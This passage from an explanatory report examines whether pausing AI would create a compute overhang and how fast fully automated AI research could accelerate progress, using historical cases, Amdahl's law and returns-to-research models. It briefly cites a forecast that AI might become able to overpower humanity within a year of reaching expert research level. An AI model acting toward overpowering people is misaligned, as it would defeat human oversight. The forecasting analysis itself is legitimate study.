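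Heninger set both technologies aside because their pauses had an internal cause, the difficulty of the next step. The fibre case does show that a technology can regain its trend when several improvements become usable together. But fibre engineers kept working on the problem during the lull, which AI researchers could do under a cap on training compute but not under a halt to all capabilities research.

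Fibre optics later went through something closer to an external pause, which Heninger did not discuss. Telecoms shares collapsed in 2000, buyers disappeared, and research moved very slowly for about five years. Laboratories sent 11 terabits a second through a single fibre in 2001 and 64 in 2011, a doubling about every four years. Progress did not return to its 1990s pace, even though faster electronics had made new ways of cleaning up the signal possible. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary fibre was also nearing its physical limit, which physicists put at about 200 terabits a second.

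### Alcohol, gene splicing and nuclear power

American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, should be a good test because the government banned a product and then allowed it again, but Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, explains that price and quantity data are unavailable for the Prohibition period itself. Alcohol might have become much cheaper to make by repeal, since manufacturing methods improved greatly in those years and brewers and distillers abroad kept working.

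Economists can only estimate how much people drank during Prohibition. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. It did not jump at repeal in 1933, and it took about another decade to return to the old level. Heninger infers that the cost of alcohol probably did not drop sharply at repeal. This is weak evidence, because repeal came during the Depression and alcohol consumption is a poor measure of how well brewers can make beer.

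In genetic engineering, scientists chose to pause their own research. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, until a conference could assess the dangers. Everyone complied. The conference, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, recommended that research resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving.

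Heninger describes the moratorium as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that it covered only certain ones. The moratorium did little lasting damage to the field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it slowed progress briefly, and the common rules then helped research proceed safely. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, founded Genentech in 1976. Laboratories were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules in the process.

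None of this can be called catch-up growth, because nobody has a measured trend to compare it with. Berg recalls that useful drugs and crops took longer to arrive than scientists at Asilomar had predicted, partly because manipulating genes for practical purposes was unexpectedly hard. Biologists also had no resource that, like AI chips, could accumulate during the moratorium and be used in bulk as soon as it ended.

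Heninger's last case concerns what people expect of nuclear power. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. Supporters now say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Heninger argues that if they believed in overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict reactors a million times cheaper than today's. That trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and Heninger concedes that it would probably not have lasted. Reactors could not become a million times cheaper in any case, because they would still need concrete and steel.

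Governments have not lifted the rules, so nobody has seen what would happen if they did. One commenter on the study thought there is an overhang of reactor designs, because engineers have developed several better generations that utilities have hardly built. He expected growth after deregulation to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster afterwards. The same could happen in AI after a pause long enough for engineers to leave and suppliers to close.

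### Why rebounds might be rare

Heninger offered three explanations, which he called speculative. The first is that bans seldom end completely. Legislators have more reason to pass rules than to repeal them, and the coalition that won a temporary ban will still be there when it is due to expire. The Republican Party campaigned for years against Obamacare, the health insurance law of 2010, but could not repeal it even when it controlled the whole government. Heninger also cites research on closely fought state referendums, which found that about 40% of the policies at stake were still in force both a few decades and a century later, though this also means that most of them did end.

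Part of this reasoning applies poorly to AI in 2026. Heninger expects a ban to leave the industry with less money and influence to fight it, but AI companies under a cap on training would keep their revenue and could afford to campaign for repeal throughout the pause. Even a permanent cap would leave the stockpile available to a developer that evaded the cap or a country that abandoned a treaty.

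His second explanation is hype. New technologies often lose money and depend on investors who hope for large profits later. Even a temporary ban gives investors reason to doubt those profits and students reason to choose another career. Capital might return quickly afterwards, but skilled people would take longer. The fibre-optic crash supports this explanation, but the recombinant DNA moratorium does not, since entrepreneurs entered the field during it and just after. That pause, however, was short and was meant to let the work continue safely. AI now lies somewhere between the two cases, because its developers have plenty of paying customers but the cloud companies depend on lenders' confidence. Researchers would have good reason to stay in the field under a cap, but much less under a long halt.

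Heninger's third explanation is the falling-demand objection, that a pause removes one of the main customers for chips. His own best case supports this. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving while the racers waited. The AI industry is a very large customer for advanced chips, so a pause could slow their improvement, though less so if people are allowed to keep using existing models.

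He concluded that overhang is plausible enough to worry about but should not be the default forecast. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all. His explanations make that a reasonable forecast for a long halt to all capabilities research, but they apply much less to a cap of a year or two that leaves the AI business running.

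### Limits of the historical evidence

The search is less decisive than its several hundred graphs suggest, because a technology that nobody paused cannot show whether paused technologies catch up. The relevant cases are technologies that had an external pause, an input that kept improving and then a complete end to the restriction. Heninger names hardly any, and the one that fits best did show a partial rebound. One commenter wanted the summary to give the number of close comparisons and how many of them matched. Another argued that the lack of examples mainly shows how rare pauses are. Heninger replied that his examples only resembled overhang, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like it.

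A graph of records also shows nothing between one record and the next, so readers can't tell from it whether everyone stopped working on a technology or people kept trying and failing. It can miss broad gains that don't produce a new record. And since Heninger searched for a return to the old trend, he was less likely to notice a technology that grew unusually fast after a pause but never regained the trend. He did find that sudden jumps, which are uncommon, follow accelerating growth more often than they follow a pause. A commenter suggested looking at cases in which the patent on an important input expired, its price fell, and manufacturers could suddenly afford far more of it. Patents expire on known dates, so researchers could collect many such cases.

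A more basic objection is that AI may differ from the technologies in the sample. A commenter at AI Impacts argued that many technologies show no overhang because their bottleneck is research into the technology itself, whereas AI's bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. For example, physicists who had exhausted an accelerator design needed a new idea, and more of the old components would have helped little. AI developers can often get a better model by using more chips.

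The objection is about half right, because AI can make unusually direct use of stockpiled chips, its main input, but chips alone would not bring it back to trend. On Epoch AI's central estimates, training compute supplies about 41% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share is higher if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many software gains depend on larger scale.

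### Warships between the wars

Commenters also proposed a case that Heninger had not considered, the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. It practically stopped the great powers from building new battleships, and the treaty limits lasted until 1936. Aircraft improved rapidly in the meantime. By one commenter's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. Counting each escort carrier as 30% of a large one, he calculated that the carrier fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers to 61.2 by 1945, more than eightfold.

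Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mix warships with supply vessels and are wrong by a factor of ten in places. The writer also objected that America built so many carriers because it was at war, and that with neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945. Heninger agreed that the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country chooses to spend on it.

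The navies are therefore poor evidence of technological catch-up, but they show how countries behave under a limit. The United States improved the performance of its ships within the permitted weight, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan left the treaty. A cap on training compute would give AI developers similar reasons to get more out of each permitted run. The wartime building also shows that a restriction may end because of a crisis, when governments will pay almost anything to expand quickly. In forecasting a slow restart, Heninger assumes that investors would be more cautious than those governments.

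### Two surges within AI

Another commenter thought overhangs had already occurred in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, because researchers had often beaten earlier results soon after better hardware let them try larger models. The best-known example involved graphics chips, which Nvidia and its competitors had spent years improving for video games and which also suited the calculations in neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards and won a leading image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Other researchers soon turned to the same kind of hardware.

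This matches Sandberg's original idea of an overhang quite closely. The hardware was cheap and plentiful before most AI researchers had a use for it, and, as with jet engines, another industry had paid for its development. But the researchers had been held back by the lack of a convincing demonstration and of large collections of labelled images to train on, rather than by a law. Few of them had plans and money ready to use the chips, whereas AI companies would have both at the end of a pause, so the effect of a policy pause could be quicker. It could also be smaller, because companies that already use nearly all the chips they can get have less unused hardware to turn to.

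A second surge followed OpenAI's preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning had used little compute compared with the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Once developers saw that it worked, they could move chips to it from other work and so expand it much faster than their chip supply was growing. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it thirtyfold by giving it 30%. After that, it can grow little faster than the whole budget.

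The surge in reinforcement learning is good evidence that AI developers can use a large increase in compute soon after they find a purpose for it, which is a premise of the overhang argument. Unlike at the end of a pause, though, the compute was already in use elsewhere and researchers had never stopped work. Developers could also increase compute from one model to the next and correct mistakes as they went, which a single large jump after a cap would not allow.

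## Thought experiments and researchers' judgements about AI research without people

No field has replaced all its researchers at once, so history is little help in predicting what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Forecasters have relied instead on thought experiments and the judgement of current AI researchers, backed by some rough arithmetic.

### Where research loses time

In an ordinary experiment, a researcher thinks of a change to a training method, designs a test, writes the code and waits for chips to become available. When the run ends, someone has to interpret the results and choose the next test. If that test is expensive, a manager may have to approve it. If a run finishes late on a Friday, its results may sit unread until Monday.

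AI researchers could shorten most of this. They could think and write code many times faster than people. They need no rest, whereas a person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time. A company has to find and train each good human researcher, but it could start another copy of an AI researcher wherever it had spare chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) adds that millions of copies could share what they learn from their work with one another. And if AI did every step, the work would never have to pause for a person to read a result or approve a plan.

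People in the field expect this last change to matter a great deal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would "drop out" once models could judge their own answers well enough. It also quotes a professor who said that people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

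### The last human step

Any step that still needs a person limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days and people must do 10 days of the work at their usual speed. Even if AI did the other 90 days' work instantly, the project would take 10 days, so it could go at most ten times faster. If AI did its share 50 times faster, the project would take 90 ÷ 50 + 10 = 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster. If AI also did the remaining 10 days' work at that speed, the project would take two days.

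Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time that people still have to supply, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest.

| Share that still needs people | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |
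| None | 10 | 50 | no limit |

Most of the speed-up from automating research comes from automating the last few tasks. With AI that works 50 times faster than people, a company that had automated nine-tenths of its research would get less than a fifth of the speed-up it would get from automating all of it. Acceleration could therefore seem modest for years and then rise steeply as the last human tasks were automated, even if AI improved smoothly.

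The rule is stricter than real life in one respect, because it treats research as a fixed series of steps. In practice, one person can supervise several projects, and a manager who is holding everything up can approve plans in batches or check them less carefully. But h can also stand for something other than people, such as a training run that takes a month however clever the researchers are, and the effect on the total is the same.

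Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, contrasts two views of how much AI could speed up AI progress in his slides *AI accelerating AI progress*. In the first, more input gives more output, so if thinking drives half of AI progress, ten times as much thinking makes progress about five times faster. In the second, experiments, safety work and people in the loop keep the speedup below a factor of two, however much thinking is available. Both results can come from assuming that thinking drives half of progress. If thinking and the other inputs contribute separately, the speedup is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5. If they are successive steps in one process, Amdahl's law gives 1.8. Davidson wrote that nobody knows which view is right.

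### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Davidson also wrote *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), a guest post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog of Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. He was responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who was reassured that each GPT model had improved on the last by a fairly predictable amount. Davidson agreed that progress would probably stay continuous but argued that it would become extremely fast, because the chips that train a model can run so many copies of it.

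He started from an outside estimate that OpenAI used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and assumed that training took four months, or about 10⁷ seconds. A model produces one token in each forward pass, which is a single run of the calculation from input to output. He estimated that each pass takes 10¹² operations.

- operations per second during training: 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸
- forward passes per second: 3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3 million
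- tasks at once, at ten tokens a second each: 300,000

He then supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, and that GPT-6 would repeat the step. Because training compute would grow faster than the compute needed to run a copy, the number of simultaneous tasks would rise to about 3 million with GPT-5 and 30 million with GPT-6. If each pass of GPT-6 were worth a tenth of a second of an average OpenAI researcher's thought, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. OpenAI could also run fewer researchers at higher speed, for example 100,000 at 100 times human speed instead of 10 million at human speed. Davidson's best guess, based on his own model of takeoff, was that AI would go from expert level at AI research to being able to overpower humanity in less than a year.

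The slides repeat the calculation for a hypothetical system that can fully automate AI research:

- training compute: 3 × 10²⁷ operations over four months, or 3 × 10²⁰ a second
- cost of one forward pass: 7 × 10¹² operations
- forward passes per second: 3 × 10²⁰ ÷ (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 40 million

At ten passes a second for each researcher, that makes about 4 million researchers.

Davidson overestimated how much computation models would need per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, as released, needs between 1 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, fewer than he had assumed for GPT-4. Fewer operations per token allow more copies to run, but current models also write far more tokens to complete a piece of work. Epoch therefore divided the tokens that OpenAI could produce in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number that make up a day's work. It measured a day's work in two ways. A person thinks the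 equivalent of roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Combining the two measures gave about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to estimate between 2 million and 200 million researchers for OpenAI alone. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A report by Jason Li in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models.

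These figures don't show that today's models could do the jobs. Epoch counts only work that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than a current model. The first such system might cost much more, perhaps because it has to make many attempts at each problem and keep the best. But even if each AI researcher needed 100 times as many tokens as Epoch assumes, OpenAI could run 70,000 of them, compared with Epoch's estimate of around 10,000 staff at all the leading AI companies combined. It is fairly safe to conclude that a company able to automate its research would have far more researchers than it has now, though the number of researchers doesn't show how much faster they would make progress.

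### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tried to answer the question by reversing it. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that draws out what people already believe. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of the essay, and the estimates are his. He imagined three AI companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

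| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company today | what a leading company would have after hiring rapidly | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

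NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it automates its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times faster than a person and so do 50 years' work in one calendar year. The company still owns 10 million chips, but a year's use of them, spread over 50 years of work, is equivalent to using only 200,000 chips at a time. The number of copies and their speed are close to those in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Greenblatt's factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working round the clock.

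He starts with SlowCorp, which has a week instead of a year and a fifth as many staff, none of them better than today's median. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if so much less labour makes research at least ten times slower, a similar increase should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would be about 20 times faster. Chan and colleagues also reason from a cut in labour, observing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked a tenth as fast.

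The step down in headcount is fivefold and the step up is fiftyfold because Greenblatt allowed for the difficulty of dividing work among more people. Economists often represent this by raising the number of workers to a power below one. He used 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger ones, which means that extra workers add much less at the larger companies. Since 5 to the power 0.7 is 3.1 and 50 to the power 0.3 is 3.2, the two steps have about the same effect on output.

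He also considered why the comparison might fail. People lose time starting a job, so a week may yield less than a fiftieth of what a year does, and he accepted that this makes SlowCorp somewhat worse than a fair mirror image of AutomatedCorp. A few brilliant researchers may also matter more than a high average, in which case SlowCorp loses more by lacking them than AutomatedCorp gains by having 200,000 of them. Otherwise, he thought, there is no good reason to believe that extra labour stops helping at just the level companies have now. Aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, and who have only median researchers but as much compute as we do, could try the same thought experiment. Our NormalCorp would be roughly their AutomatedCorp, and an alien who expected little from automation would be badly wrong.

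Greenblatt did not expect a multiplier of 20 to produce 20 years of AI progress in one year, because the multiplier applies to algorithms, not to the growth of compute, and could fall as good ideas became harder to find. He thought at least three years' worth of overall progress in the first year would be somewhat hard to avoid.

The thought experiment is a useful test of consistency, because anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely slowed but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster needs to explain the difference. But it does not measure anything. The estimate of 20 rests on the estimate of 10, which is a guess about a company that has never existed. Greenblatt acknowledges that anyone who expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

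### Scarce experiments and steps that cannot be hurried

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that anybody can judge SlowCorp fairly, because it has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and today's methods of AI development were designed around a completely different ratio of chips to people. If SlowCorp appeared tomorrow, it would struggle simply because nobody had built tools for it. A company that had always worked within those limits would have automated more of its testing and arranged its training runs to finish in a day. The commenter thought it would still be slower than NormalCorp, but had no idea by how much. This is a serious problem for the argument, since SlowCorp seems so hopeless partly because it has had no time to adapt, whereas AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of working time to adapt to its own situation.

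Greenblatt had argued that AI research cannot depend on a narrow balance between labour and compute, because the compute available for it had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and was still useful. One commenter replied that the scarce resource is experiments close in size to the largest current training run. The largest runs grew along with compute, so the number of such experiments did not rise much. The commenter also said that many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, and that some cannot be tested on small models at all. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak for the experiments to show anything.

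Greenblatt found it implausible that experiments that are large in absolute terms would tell researchers so little about still larger models. He suggested that AutomatedCorp could also develop smaller models, trained with about 10²⁵ operations, a thousandth of the compute it could use, so that it could run many experiments near full size. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might not matter much at 20 times the normal speed. The commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible. The two did not settle how well small experiments predict large ones, and formal estimates of the compute bottleneck depend heavily on the same unknown.

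Some work also has to happen in order. One commenter recalled the joke about the manager who hires nine women to have a baby in one month, and said that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. The commenter thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, likewise argues that progress may depend on how well research can be divided among millions of AI workers and the results combined. The reply to the commenter was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are faster as well as more numerous. Even if dividing the work were so inefficient that 50 times as many workers did only five times as much, each would still think 50 times faster.

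Thinking faster doesn't help while a researcher waits for an experiment to finish. Amdahl's law gives a rough check on the estimate of 20. Leaving aside the gains from having more and better researchers, working 50 times faster makes research 20 times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than about 3% of current research time, or 11 days a year. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more. A company that had to sit idle through one such run every year could speed up its research at most fourfold.

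No company sits idle in this way, and Davidson's slides list several ways to wait less. A developer whose training methods become about three times more efficient can finish the same training run in one month instead of three. Researchers can improve a finished model without a new training run by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples or giving it better tools. They can also make experiments smaller and shorter, and stop unpromising ones early. Chan and colleagues think such workarounds are plausible but say it is unclear how much they can help. A figure of 20 therefore requires AI researchers to be both fast and very good at avoiding delays.

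### Five researchers' estimates

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Davidson put a similar scenario to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their answers. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that person's skills but works 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour (30 × 30). Compute for training and experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on separate, additional chips.

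The interviewers first asked each researcher how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone. They then asked how soon the company would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years, although some researchers answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Progress with and without automation | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 |
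| 2 | 2–10 | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 |

Forethought summarises this as a pace perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, though only one person gave a figure above 10.

The answers also differ in how the speed-up changes over time. Researcher 4 expected three years' progress in under four months, but thought the next seven years' worth would take about three more years, which is only a little over twice the normal pace. Researcher 5 expected a slower start, with three years' progress in the first year and the next seven years' worth in at most one more. Whether the speed-up fades, as Researcher 4 expected, or builds on itself matters more for a software intelligence explosion than the initial multiplier does.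 The scenario was poorly suited to testing this because it fixed the copies' skills at the level of the staff they replaced.

Most of the five named the time and compute that experiments need as the main limit. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not speed things up enormously. Another pointed to robotics, where data from the physical world arrives slowly no matter how much thinking is available. Davidson has since argued, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), that data shortages would slow but not stop such an acceleration.

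The researchers disagreed widely about how much AI labour could get out of the same chips. Estimates of the gain from experiments without bugs ranged from 5% to a factor of five. Researcher 3 suggested that allocating chips and staff better could bring a gain of 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 4 thought it would hardly matter. Several expected cheaper coding to allow many more small experiments, but cautioned that some methods work only at large scale. One proposed using most of the AI workers to write training data. Large teams of copies would work together on hard problems, and the company would then train the next model to match the teams' output. Another thought a company short of compute would have its AI workers do profitable work elsewhere and buy more chips with the earnings.

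Interviews like these are good evidence of where practitioners lose time, which all five had experienced first-hand, but much weaker evidence for a numerical estimate. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. None of the five had worked in a company like the one in the scenario, and they answered before reasoning models or capable coding agents existed. The range of 2 to 20 is the spread of a few guesses, and the true figure could easily lie outside it.

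Field and colleagues interviewed a larger group, 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They asked mainly about risks and policy, so their study provides no comparable multipliers. Compute was again the most frequently mentioned constraint, coming up in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself in this way.

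Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they held this view because they had watched progress from the inside. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and some company researchers admitted that people who already believe this are more likely to join. More interviews would not show which side is right. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise. An AI company could test part of the question directly by giving some research teams much less labour than others but the same compute, and comparing what they discover.

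## Mathematical models of automated AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economic models of research show why it might not. AI systems that do AI research would supply more research labour as they improved, but each further improvement would be harder to find. An initial speed-up could build on itself or fade, depending on which effect is stronger. Even complete automation of AI research therefore does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

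### Diminishing returns and the meaning of r

Most of the models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of software = constant × R^λ ÷ S^β

S is the level of software, and doubling it lets a developer get the same results from half the compute. R is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent λ, like the powers Greenblatt applied to headcount, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

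While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate then depends on S^(λ − β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ ÷ β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

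The ratio r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, the total amount of research done so far. Suppose r is 2 and researchers never duplicate work, so λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41 (the square root of 2) times as much research as the last. But the last doubling also doubled the AI workforce, so the next one takes only 1.41 ÷ 2 = 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even with twice the workforce. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

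| Months taken by each doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

If r stayed at 2, all the later doublings together would take less than 15 months, however many there were, so software would become infinitely good in under two years. That is impossible because software has physical limits, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches them. The useful question is how much progress happens before then. A value of λ below 1 makes the acceleration and the slowdown more gradual, but the threshold for r is still 1.

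### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r from data on research done by people, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In March 2025, Forethought collected evidence on efficiency. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For machine translation, the doubling time was four to six months. For language models, it was about eight months for training, and the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running. It concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which would put r above 1.

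In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, the field with the best data. They then adjusted it for differences between the past and a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
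| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate of r is above the threshold only because of the adjustments. The first doubles r, on the grounds that a more capable AI researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which pointed to factors of about 1.7 and 2.5. Without it, the remaining adjustments would leave r at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allowed for a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and thought it about 60% likely that progress would at first accelerate.

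Other estimates also straddle the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimates are inaccurate.

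How fast progress accelerates depends on more than r. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas most models assume that it less than doubles the pace because researchers get in one another's way. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, which Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years. If fixed compute for experiments also halves the benefit of extra labour, as Davidson and Houlden assume, it takes six years. However, Chan and colleagues' calculation is cautious in that it starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate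 jump from the arrival of millions of AI researchers.

### Forethought's forecast

Davidson published a larger model of AI takeoff in 2023 that included spending on compute and improvements in chips. His model with Houlden is simpler. It starts from the scenario that Forethought put to five researchers in 2024, in which AI copies of a company's staff give it 900 times as much labour. In the model, though, compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check for safety. Three parameters largely determine the result.

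| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly researchers' opinions. Davidson and Houlden converted the five researchers' estimates of overall progress into a tenfold speed-up of software progress. Other researchers had told the AI 2027 team that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40%, and the team used this to estimate a 21-fold speed-up. A simple formula in which labour and compute matter equally gave a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

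The distance to the limits is even more speculative. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. They widened this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six, then added four to ten more orders of magnitude for ways AI could learn better than a brain. For instance, brains seem to have far more connections than a person's experience can train, judging by Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing the size of an AI model against its training data. James Tillman, a colleague of Davidson's, doubts this step. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he objects that by the same rule an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

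Davidson and Houlden drew many random combinations of values from these ranges and simulated each one. The table shows how often AI made a given amount of progress within a year or within four months.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

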